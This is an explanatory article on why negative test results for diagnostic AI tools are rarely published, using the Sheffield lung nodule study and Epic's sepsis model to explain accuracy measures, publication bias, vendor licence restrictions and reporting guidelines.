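# Why negative benchmark results for AI diagnostic tools get published, and what a failing system says about the field

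## What counts as a negative result for a diagnostic AI?

Diagnostic AI is software that takes patient data, such as a scan or a written case description, and returns a finding or a diagnosis. Some products do a single job, such as marking suspicious spots on a chest X-ray. Doctors can also put medical questions to general-purpose models, the large AI models behind chatbots, which aren't designed for one medical task. Vendors, the companies that make or sell diagnostic AI, publish their own test results. Hospitals and universities also run tests, and they sometimes publish one in which a product does badly.

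A typical case comes from Sheffield, England. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) tested a Samsung product on 5,722 consecutive chest X-rays that family doctors had requested. The software already had regulatory approval in the United States and Europe. It missed more than a third of the lung cancers and raised a false alarm on about one in six cancer-free X-rays, and the researchers judged it unsuitable for their patients.

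One could reasonably question the purpose of such a paper, since a hospital choosing software needs one product that works and learns nothing about other vendors' products from a bad score for Samsung's. The strength of this objection depends on what the Sheffield test established, and therefore on how these tests work.

### How researchers test a diagnostic AI

Each test evaluates a system, meaning one named product or model, in one version, with one set of settings. Researchers collect cases, run the system on each, and compare its output with the reference standard, the answer they treat as correct, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of an expert panel. For a yes-or-no question, *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) sets out the results in a table with four cells, for the ill patients the test flags, the ill patients it misses, the healthy patients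 it flags by mistake and the healthy patients it does not flag. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known answers and a scoring rule, on which anyone can compare systems. An external validation is a test on patients from a place or time that was not used to build the system.

A diagnostic AI's score depends on the reference standard, which is what researchers choose to count as the correct answer. In Sheffield, the software caught 54.5% of the nodules (small spots on the lung) that radiologists had mentioned in their reports. Measured against the cancer team's final diagnoses, the same software caught 60.9% of 92 cancers. A consultant then looked again at those 92 X-rays and could see the cancer on only 75 of them, of which the software had caught 68.0%. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* explains that researchers can rarely be certain who has the disease, so a study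 measures how well the test agrees with the reference standard.

The choice of reference standard can considerably change a tool's measured accuracy. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. An almost identical version had caught 97% of cases in a laboratory collection, where the experts judged the same images as the software. In the trial, IDx-DR caught 87%. The researchers attributed the drop partly to a stricter reference, since the trial's expert readers worked from wider, stereoscopic photographs.

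### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is the figure a doctor needs when reading a flagged scan.

Suppose family doctors send 10,000 patients for a chest X-ray, 140 of them have lung cancer, and the AI system has a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 90%. The proportion with cancer is realistic, since Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) cite a rate of 1.4% for X-rays requested in primary care in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

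| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 109 | 986 | 1,095 |
| Not flagged | 31 | 8,874 | 8,905 |
| Total | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

The system finds 109 of the 140 cancers and raises 986 false alarms. Its positive predictive value is 109 divided by 1,095, so about one in ten of its flags is correct. Bramley and colleagues estimated a similar value for a real product. In one configuration, it had a sensitivity of 90.8%, a specificity of 90.0% and, assuming 1% of the patients had a detectable cancer, a positive predictive value of 8.4%.

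The low figure comes from the mix of patients. Healthy people outnumber ill ones by seventy to one here, so a 10% error rate on the healthy group produces far more false alarms than the system has correct flags in the ill group. Before Sheffield, researchers had tried the Samsung software on 800 X-rays, three quarters of which showed cancer. On a set like that, the system in the table would flag 468 of the 600 cancers and only 20 of the 200 normal X-rays, and 96% of its flags would be right. A vendor's study and a hospital's study can therefore both be accurate and still seem to contradict each other.

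For the same reason, overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide. A program that never flagged anybody would be correct for about 98.6% of these 10,000 patients, and the system in the table for about 90%.

Many systems give each patient a score, say from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which a patient is flagged. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). It equals the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

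### Bad compared with what?

Whether a sensitivity or specificity is too low depends on what the test is for. Korevaar and colleagues point out that a test with a specificity of only 30% could be useful if it missed just one ill patient in a thousand, because 30% of healthy patients could safely skip further testing. They want researchers to base the minimum acceptable values on the test's intended use and to set them before the study starts.

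Their worked example is a study by Cohen and colleagues of symptom checklists for strep throat in children. Doctors do not want to miss the infection, so the team required a sensitivity of at least 85%. Of 100 children with a sore throat, about 35 have strep, so a checklist with that sensitivity would lead to about 30 justified prescriptions. The team wanted no more than 40 prescriptions in all, which allows 10 unnecessary ones among the 65 children without strep, or a specificity of about 85%. A checklist had to meet both minimums, because moving the threshold can raise one measure while lowering the other.

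The other standard is how well clinicians perform. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British mammograms. The system passed if the data ruled out its being worse than the first human reader by more than a 5% margin. It caught 54.1% of cancers against the reader's 43.7%, with a specificity of 94.3% against 95.2%, and passed on both measures. A test of detection alone would have been too easy because it ignores false alarms. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* three chest X-ray products all passed on detection but made between 0.065 and 0.147 false marks per examination, compared with 0.002 for human first readers.

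Sheffield's radiologists picked up 61 of the 92 cancers in their reports and the software picked up 56, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But the software raised 943 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 110. If every flag had led to a CT scan, the software would have sent 999 cases for one and the radiologists 171. The software fell short of what the clinic needed, even though its sensitivity of 60.9% was within the range of 51.1% to 79.1% it had achieved in four earlier collections.

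### Negative, inconclusive and invalid

A result is negative when a system fails to reach the performance claimed or needed in a sound test. Both conditions matter because two other outcomes look similar.

A result is inconclusive when the test is too small or too noisy to tell success from failure. Every measured score has a confidence interval, the range of true values that are plausible given the data. The system has passed if the whole interval lies above the required minimum and failed if it lies wholly below. If the interval includes the minimum, the result is inconclusive. Five of the six strep checklists scored below the 85% minimum on sensitivity or specificity. The sixth, Attia's rule, scored above the minimum on both, but its intervals extended below 85%. Cohen and colleagues counted it as insufficient and added that a larger sample might change that conclusion. Korevaar and colleagues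 later calculated that a test of a checklist with a true sensitivity of 92% would need 179 infected children, which means testing about 511 children in all.

Comparisons with clinicians have the same problem. Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, counted 67 invasive breast cancers in an Australian screening programme, including some found only later. The AI put 59 of them in its highest risk group, and the radiologists recalled 54. The AI's lead was 7.5 percentage points, with an interval from 5 points in the radiologists' favour to 20 in the AI's. The researchers called the two comparable, but on this measure the data also fit an AI that is much better or slightly worse than the radiologists.

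The choice of minimum can decide the result. The IDx-DR trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, and its confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2% was well above that. With a minimum of 85%, the same data would have been inconclusive. This is the best reason to set the minimum in advance, but most researchers don't. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies, of which only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims.

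An invalid test can also look like a negative result, but the fault is in the testing. Somebody may have mislabelled the cases, or a scoring script may have marked "heart attack" wrong because the answer key had "myocardial infarction". Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on machine learning research in general, list bad tuning, the wrong type of test problem and faulty code as causes of false failures. They add that the same sloppiness also produces false successes.

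A negative result can also be only partly valid. Samsung's software looks for nodules, which are under 30 mm across, and most of the visible cancers it missed in Sheffield were larger masses that it wasn't trained to find. It would be fair to exclude those misses, but the false alarms would still count, and about 70% of them involved normal anatomy, such as the end of a rib.

### New methods and old ones

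Karl and colleagues define a negative result loosely, as any experiment that cannot reject the hypothesis that a method is no better than existing ones. Taken literally, that would include tests too small to detect a real improvement. More usefully, they distinguish a new method that fails to beat established ones from a well-regarded existing method that does worse than expected when retested.

Medicine has many negative results for both new and established methods. One example for a new method is a deep learning model that predicts radiologists' standard risk categories from breast MRI scans. Hall (2026), in *Study Reveals Mixed Results with Deep Learning Model for Breast MRI*, reports that in external validation the model's AUC was more than 14 percent below that of the radiologists, the established method.

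The Epic Sepsis Model is an existing method that had a negative result in outside tests. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, released it in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals began using it. Epic's own studies reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65.

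The two kinds matter to different people. The breast MRI result mainly interests other developers, while the sepsis result mattered to hospitals that were already acting on the alerts. Karl and colleagues think that failures of existing methods are also published more often, as part of a wider publication bias, the tendency to publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones.

### How much a failure covers

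Even a sound negative result can carry conclusions of very different size. From the Sheffield test, someone might conclude any of the following:

1. Version 1.0 of Samsung's software did badly on the patients of one Sheffield hospital trust.
2. Samsung's lung nodule software does badly.
3. Neural networks trained on collections rich in cancer do badly on ordinary patients' chest X-rays.
4. AI cannot find lung cancer on chest X-rays.

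Maiter and colleagues observed the first. They lean towards the third when they name unrepresentative training data as a likely cause. The fourth is a conclusion about AI in general drawn from a test of one system.

Even a result for one version at one hospital may not apply to the whole product, as the sepsis model shows. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the original version gave AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different technique and can be adjusted to each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions side by side at four American health systems. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 depending on the site,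 and the new one scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and was higher at every site. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also differed between sites. It was 14 out of 100 at one and 37 at another. So "the Epic Sepsis Model performs poorly" was a fair summary of some hospitals' experience with the first version but is wrong about the second, although more than 100 organisations were still running the first in August 2025.

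The Sheffield paper and others like it leave two questions open. Why publish a failure if a buyer needs only one system that works? And what can we conclude about the higher levels on that list from a failure at the first?

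## Which failures get published, and which do not?

Papers like the one from Sheffield are rare. Several research groups have tried to measure how rare, most of them in radiology.

Radiomics turns a scan into hundreds or thousands of numerical features and searches them for patterns that reveal a disease or predict its course. *NEgatiVE results in Radiomics research (NEVER)* (Kocak, Bulut and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 149 radiomics studies from leading clinical radiology journals and found only one that reported a negative result. Of the 149 studies, 66 did not compare radiomics with any other method, and 121 had no external validation.

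A study that doesn't compare a new method with an established one can't show that the new one fails to beat it. So some failures are missing from the count because nobody ran a test that could have found them, rather than because someone hid the results.

Other reviewers have found much the same. Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues (2026), in *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, cite a review of radiomics for glioma, a brain tumour, in which 26 of 27 studies were positive. They also point out that radiomics has about 19,000 entries in PubMed, the main index of medical research, but almost no tools in routine clinical use. If nearly every study had succeeded, more tools would probably have reached the clinic. A review of AI for diseases of the brain's blood vessels, *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, found only a handful of studies with negative or null findings.

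Some psychology journals accept Registered Reports, which they agree to publish whatever the outcome, so these papers give a rough idea of how many negative results to expect without filtering. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers had positive results, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Psychologists may choose the format for their riskier ideas, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, the share of positive papers is higher in radiomics than among psychology's standard papers.

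Many published successes are also weaker than they look. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed competing methods. Only 13% of the papers on classification (sorting images into categories such as ill and healthy) and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining an organ or a tumour) backed the claim with a significance test.

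The typical lead in a classification paper was one percentage point, and the typical test set had 500 images, so the new method got about five more images right. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that each lead arose by chance, which was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58%. A team would need at least 4,000 images to support a one-point lead. The researchers had to estimate from other data how often two methods are right about the same images, but their conclusion held when they varied that estimate. By the definitions in the previous section, most of these papers report an inconclusive comparison as a success.

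### Following studies from start to finish

To find studies that were never published, researchers need a list drawn up before publication, such as a conference programme or a trial registry. A count of published papers leaves out any negative study that went unpublished.

*Publication bias in diagnostic imaging* (2020) tracked abstracts on the accuracy of imaging tests from the 2011 and 2012 meetings of the Radiological Society of North America. Five years later, 75% of the abstracts with positive conclusions had become full papers, compared with 53% of those with neutral conclusions and 33% of those with negative ones.

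That is a large difference, but it can't account for the radiomics count. If researchers present 100 positive and 100 negative studies at a conference, these rates turn 75 of the positive studies and 33 of the negative ones into papers, so 69% of the papers are positive. To get from an even split to 148 positives out of 149, negative studies would have to be published much less often. If radiomics resembles the rest of imaging, most of its missing failures were never presented at a conference or never happened.

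Cherpak, Korevaar and colleagues reached a different answer using abstracts from the same two meetings. In *Reporting bias in imaging research*, they calculated Youden's index for 405 abstracts. The index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a useless test scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The abstracts that became papers averaged 0.76 and the others 0.72, a barely statistically significant difference. Health Imaging's *Researchers ask* reported that a different analysis in the final version of the study found no link between accuracy and publication.

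The two findings are compatible. The accuracy a test needs depends on its purpose, so Youden's index is a poor guide to whether researchers thought their study had succeeded. Their own conclusion is a better guide, and it predicted publication well. Both studies cover imaging tests in general, from before deep learning was common in radiology, so applying their figures to AI is an extrapolation.

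Negative studies that do get published may also take longer to appear. AuntMinnie's *AJR* reports that Treanor and colleagues timed 516 imaging studies from completion to publication and found that those with positive conclusions came out faster. A delay matters more for software than for most medical tests, because the vendor may be selling a new version by the time the negative results are published.

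The best evidence on AI comes from *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru et al., 2025). It searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of medical studies, and found 842 AI studies that had finished between 2010 and 2023. Of the 316 that had finished before 2021, early enough to allow three years for reporting, 65 (20.6%) had disclosed results within that time, on the register or in a journal. Trials disclosed results more often than observational studies, and randomised trials did so most often, at 36.5%.

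Computer scientists often post preprints instead of waiting for a journal, which could have explained the missing publications. But Maru and colleagues searched six preprint servers and found only eight further studies, though their method could have missed papers that don't give the registration number in the expected place. They also compared AI trials with other trials on the same register, and most of the other groups reported results more often. One earlier analysis found that 60.7% of cancer trials had reported within two years, though the law or the funder may have required those teams to report.

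Maru and colleagues did not sort the studies by outcome, so nobody knows how many of the 251 unreported ones were failures. With four in five studies unreported, even a modest preference for positive results could distort the published literature.

Researchers who pool many studies also look for missing results indirectly, with a funnel plot. They plot each study's result against its size. Small studies scatter widely around the true value and should land on both sides of it, so a lopsided plot suggests that small studies with poor results are missing. The findings for diagnostic AI are mixed:

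- *Artificial intelligence-based models in predicting acute exacerbations and diagnosing pediatric asthma* found a strongly lopsided plot for systems that diagnose asthma in children (P < 0.001).
- Pozzi and colleagues cite a lopsided plot for radiomics of the heart (P = 0.017).
- *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosing Obstructive Sleep Apnea Using Photoplethysmography* found no clear sign of missing studies (P = 0.14). The pooled accuracy barely moved even when the researchers assumed that up to 60% of studies had gone unpublished.
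- *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium*, on a parasitic infection, also found no significant sign (P = 0.13).

The test is weak when there are few studies, and a plot can be lopsided for other reasons, such as when small studies recruit more clear-cut patients. The safest assumption is that the bias varies by task, so a favourable plot for sleep apnoea doesn't show that the asthma studies are unbiased.

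### Why researchers and editors leave failures out

The filtering starts with the researchers, who decide whether to write a study up at all. *Reflections on Publishing a Negative Study* describes how William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics in Oregon, faced that decision. His team built a machine learning model to find patients with undiagnosed acute intermittent porphyria, a rare and sometimes disabling disease. They ran it on more than 200,000 health records and reviewed the records of the 100 patients it ranked highest. Twenty-two had the typical symptoms, but nobody had considered the diagnosis. Only seven agreed to a simple, free urine test, and none of them had the disease.

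Hersh could not tell why. The hospital may have had few undiagnosed cases to find, the model may have been poor, or the wrong patients may have come forward. The result is inconclusive by the standard of the previous section, and it makes a weak story for a paper. He published it anyway, as a short report, partly because patients had taken part. He cites Iain Chalmers, a British advocate of evidence-based medicine, who considered failing to publish studies with patients a form of scientific misconduct.

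Most researchers have weaker reasons to publish negative results and stronger reasons not to. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, lists likely rejection, time taken from other work, the lack of citations, and funders who want good news. It draws on earlier work from other fields and offers no measurements for AI. Radiology Business' *Imaging studies with positive titles, findings cited more frequently* describes an analysis of more than 900 imaging studies of diagnostic accuracy, in which those with positive conclusions received 0.54 citations a month, those with neutral conclusions 0.42, and those with negative conclusions 0.34. At those rates, a positive study would receive about 32 citations over five years and a negative one about 20. An academic whose promotion depends on citations therefore has reason to spend the time on other work instead of writing up a negative result.

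Most of the selection against negative results in radiology happens before submission, although researchers often blame editors. Of 1,000 accuracy studies submitted to two major radiology journals in 2017 and 2018, about 90% had positive conclusions. After adjusting for differences such as sample size, the odds of acceptance for a positive study were less than half those for a neutral or negative one. Two radiology conferences, which received another 1,000 abstracts, showed no clear preference. Authors may hold back negative work because they wrongly expect editors to reject it.

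Machine learning conferences may be less likely to accept negative results. MICCAI accepts about 30% of submissions, and Christodoulou and colleagues say its review process emphasizes improvements over existing methods. A paper that reports no improvement would presumably have trouble getting in, but their study covered only accepted papers, so this is a guess.

### What vendors can prevent

A vendor controls access to its product, so the simplest way to avoid a bad score is to stay out of the test, as several companies did when researchers organised a comparison of eye-screening software in England. A vendor can also test its product privately and not publish the result. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, suggests that unsuccessful evaluations of commercial systems may go unpublished more often than others, but gives no figures.

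The registry data don't show that companies are unusually secretive. Of completed company-sponsored studies, 13.7% reached a journal within three years, compared with 15.1% for universities and 12.4% for hospitals. But the registry contains only studies that someone chose to register, so a vendor's private test on a hospital's old scans would not appear in it.

Some vendors go further and restrict what their customers may publish. Arterys sold online software for analysing medical images. Section 2 of its *End User License Agreement* (2022), which is still on the website of Tempus, another health technology company, bars customers from making public the results of "any internal performance testing or benchmarking studies" without the company's written consent. A hospital that ran its own version of the Sheffield test on such a product would need the vendor's permission to publish the results.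 The clause covers all results, but a company has little reason to withhold consent for good ones.

DeepHealth's *End User License Agreement* (2026), which covers software that includes tools for breast, lung, prostate and brain imaging, appears milder. Customers must let a DeepHealth employee review any scientific results before publishing or presenting them, but the agreement gives the reviewer no explicit power to block a paper. It also forbids customers to use the software for competitive analysis, or for any purpose "that is to the Licensor's commercial disadvantage". A cautious hospital lawyer could read that as a ban on publishing a head-to-head comparison, in which researchers test several systems on the same patients with the same scoring. It is unclear whether a court would enforce it that way, and a hospital may not want to risk a legal dispute.

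Two licences show that such terms exist for diagnostic AI and that at least one vendor was still issuing them in March 2026, but two are too few to show how common the terms are.

### The American rule against gag clauses

The United States limits clauses of this kind for one class of software, health IT, which mostly means electronic health record systems. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a company that wants government certification for its health IT must not prohibit or restrict communication about matters such as the product's usability.

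The federal regulation *§ 170.403 Communications* (eCFR, as of August 2026) bars developers of certified software from restricting what people say about its usability, its security, its ability to exchange data with other systems or their experience of using it. Developers also may not enforce older contracts that break the rule. The protection is strongest when users report hazards to government agencies and patient safety organisations, which they may do even if they have to disclose confidential information.

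The rule has gaps that matter for diagnostic AI. It applies only to certified health IT, according to *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022), a guide from ONC, the agency that runs the programme. A hospital that tests the warning system inside its health record software may therefore have protection that a hospital testing a stand-alone X-ray reader lacks. The list of protected subjects also omits accuracy, so a hospital would have to argue that missed cases are part of its experience as a user, which is plausible but not certain to succeed.

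Before a product is released, its developer may bar testing partners from discussing what they learned solely by helping to develop and test it. Once the product is on the market, the developer may no longer restrict discussion of the protected subjects. If a product does so badly in testing that the company never releases it, the restriction can last indefinitely.

The August wording of the rule may not last. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC removed 14 certification criteria and revised seven in October 2026. According to its summary, the new rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also covers the conditions that developers must meet.

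### Why some failures appear quickly

Some failures still reach print without much trouble. The Sheffield team worked for a hospital trust and a university and had no product to defend. A hospital that is considering a system or already using it needs to test it anyway, so writing a paper takes little extra work. This probably explains why outside tests of the Epic Sepsis Model found much worse performance than Epic's own, although the patients also differed. Nobody has measured whether independent teams publish a larger share of their negative results than vendors do. The registry figures show only that the two groups publish about the same share of their studies overall.

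A failure is also more interesting if people expected success. A finding that a widely used alarm such as Epic's works poorly is more newsworthy than the same finding about an unknown laboratory's model. The radiology editors accepted negative conclusions more readily than positive ones, which fits with a taste for surprises, but negative papers earned fewer citations, which suggests the opposite. Neither analysis separated famous products from obscure ones, so the idea that fame helps a failure get published is reasonable but untested.

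Benchmark makers have their own reason to want low scores. If every current model scores 98%, a benchmark can't rank them or measure progress, and reviewers will ask why anyone needs it. A paper that introduces a benchmark is therefore stronger if current systems do badly on it, and its makers can influence the scores through their choice of cases. Some drop questions that existing models already answer correctly. The resulting low scores are real, but they come from deliberately chosen hard cases, and the same systems could score much higher on a typical day's patients.

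This argument is based on how benchmarks work, and I would call it no more than likely without a study comparing scores in launch papers with scores on ordinary cases.

General-purpose models are also easy to test, because anyone with a subscription can give a chatbot a set of case descriptions without a clinical software contract or the vendor's help.

The failures published most often are easy to overlook because they appear in papers about successes, where a new method beats its rivals. Authors have a reason to present those rivals at less than their best, and a review outside medicine measured how often they do. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites this review, in which McGreivy and Hakim examined 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of them the authors claimed to beat the traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines,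 meaning that the comparison used a worse version of the traditional method than was available. Christodoulou and colleagues' five-image leads suggest that many defeats in medical imaging are just as doubtful.

### Which failures are over-represented and which are missing

Failures are most likely to be published when the system is well known, outsiders could test it without much help from its maker, and it fell short of a public claim. Examples include the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model and a popular chatbot that scores poorly on a new benchmark. Poor results for older methods are also published constantly, in papers where newer methods outperform them.

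The literature contains few reports of failures by new methods that their developers never released. It also lacks vendors' private tests, trials of products that companies then abandoned, and hospital evaluations under licences like Arterys's. Many small studies with unclear results, like Hersh's, are probably missing too. Most of this missing work would concern little-known systems, which buyers can learn least about from other sources.

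The published record is therefore probably too favourable to specialised tools whose own developers report on them, and the follow-up of conference abstracts provides some data to support this. The record may be too harsh on general-purpose models tested on new benchmarks, but that claim rests on argument alone. Readers can't work out a failure rate for either group by counting favourable and unfavourable papers.

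## What should a report of a failing system contain?

Readers learn little from counting papers, so they have to judge each negative result on its details. They need to know which product failed, on which patients and by what standard, and whether something other than the product could have caused the bad score.

### The details and the reasons for them

A report should give the version number and the date of the test, because two versions of a tool with the same name can perform very differently. The date matters most for chatbots, since a company can change the model without changing the name.

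A report should state the system's settings, because a system that fails with one set of settings may pass with another. These include the alert threshold and any adjustment for the hospital's own patients. For a general-purpose model, they also include the exact wording of the question, whether the model could search the web, and whether it was in reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering.

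The report should describe how the researchers chose the patients, how many had the disease and what kind of hospital they came from. It should also describe the reference standard. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a vendor's good score and a hospital's bad one really conflict. Readers also need to know whether the experts who settled the diagnoses had seen the system's answers, because those answers may have influenced them.

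Researchers should fix the threshold and the minimum acceptable performance before they see any results, because choosing them afterwards can change whether the system passes. Readers need confidence intervals to tell a negative result from an inconclusive one.

A breakdown of the errors helps readers decide whether a failure matters to them. For example, a hospital that wants help only with small nodules could disregard the large masses that Samsung's software missed in Sheffield, but not its false alarms.

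Finally, researchers should explain how they ruled out their own mistakes. This matters more when a system fails than when it succeeds, because mistakes such as mislabelled cases or badly formatted images usually lower the score. One check is to run the system on the kind of cases the vendor used. If it matches the vendor's published score on those cases and does badly only on the hospital's patients, the test set-up is probably sound.

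### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

The first independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model shows how these details affect an argument between researchers and a vendor. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan examined the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

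The study combined two sets of criteria to decide who had sepsis. One was the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The other required a diagnosis code for sepsis, two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure, all within six hours.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so its positive predictive value was 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total.

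The researchers also asked whether doctors would have learned anything new from the alerts. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis had both an alert and a delay in receiving antibiotics. These were the patients an alert was most likely to help, and there was about one of them for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time, mistaking its AUC for its accuracy. At the chosen threshold, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, though overall accuracy is a poor guide when only 7% of stays involve sepsis.

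### Epic's answer

Michigan's AUC was well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* included the company's reply. Epic argued that the researchers had ignored the tuning that should come before real use. It also said that their threshold, though within the range Epic had suggested, was too low for ordinary wards, and that a higher one would cut false alarms. Epic responded to the charge of secrecy by saying that customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures.

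Changing the threshold would not have fixed the model. A higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than 67% of cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The point about tuning is harder to assess. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression model with fixed weights, so a hospital could probably tune its alerts but not the formula behind them. Tuning the alerts would do little to improve the AUC.

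The University of Michigan researchers and Epic disagreed over the reference standard, meaning what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called the billing codes it used imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients.

### What later tests found

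Later tests mostly supported the Michigan team, whose AUC was close to the pooled figure of 0.65, but the model's performance varied by hospital. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Michigan's hospital is a referral centre for complicated cases, so predicting sepsis there may have been harder.

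TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* reports that Epic's model was more accurate at high thresholds than simpler scores that staff can work out from routine measurements, but that it raised alerts later and missed more cases.

Epic could cite a more favorable study from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. In that study, described in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, the warnings reached staff early. Both findings can be true, since alerts can speed up treatment in one emergency department even if the same model sorts patients badly in a large referral hospital.

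Wong and colleagues, who tested both versions in 2026, suggest several reasons for the first version's poor results. One is that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can look accurate in a vendor's test and still alert doctors to infections they already suspect. Another is limited generalisability. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic built the model on data from only three health systems, collected between 2013 and 2015.

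Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had started work on the second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, so the paper may not have prompted the new version. The company also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, and said this definition had not existed when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, two years before Epic released that model.

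Michigan was one of the four health systems in the 2026 study, so its results for the two versions can be set side by side:

| At Michigan | Version 1, 2018–19 | Version 2, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of sepsis | Combined criteria | Sepsis-3 |
| Share of stays with sepsis | 7% | 4.1% |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% |
| Specificity | 83% | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 13% |

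The new version caught nearly twice the share of cases at the same specificity. Some of the gain may come from the change of definition, and the 2026 study also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, which arose in the first hour, before a blood count was available. But the new version beat the old one on the same patients. The positive predictive value hardly changed because sepsis was rarer in the second group. At the earlier rate of 7%, the value would have been about 21%.

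Andrew Wong was the first author of both the 2021 paper, which reported the bad result, and the 2026 paper, which reported the better one. Epic now uses the 2026 paper in its defence. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes the company's response to the pooled results, which was that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair answer for hospitals with the new version, but it doesn't reassure those still running the old one.

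### What the guidelines require

Journals often ask authors to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of the facts a paper must disclose. The right checklist depends on the kind of study. No checklist guarantees a sound test, since a team can report every item honestly and still have chosen the wrong patients.

STARD covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as the one in Sheffield. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains that the 2015 version has 30 items. Authors must state the test's intended use, the reference standard, the cut-off for a positive result, the confidence intervals, how they handled missing data, and whether the people reading the tests had access to other information. Work on an AI edition began because *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* found that the 2015 list did not address the problems AI raises.

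That edition, STARD-AI, appeared in 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it adds items on the origin of the data, the labelling and preparation of cases, external evaluation and fairness. These items make the checklist longer, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists its length as a possible barrier to its use, along with the risk that AI will change faster than the checklist does.

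*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items and 50 subitems, though many apply only to certain kinds of study. Anyone who tests an existing model on a healthcare task must report its name, version and last training date, the wording of the prompts, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary from one run to the next. If only the company can inspect the model, they must also report the date of the test. TRIPOD+AI, a related guideline that Wong and colleagues followed, covers models that predict an illness from patient records.

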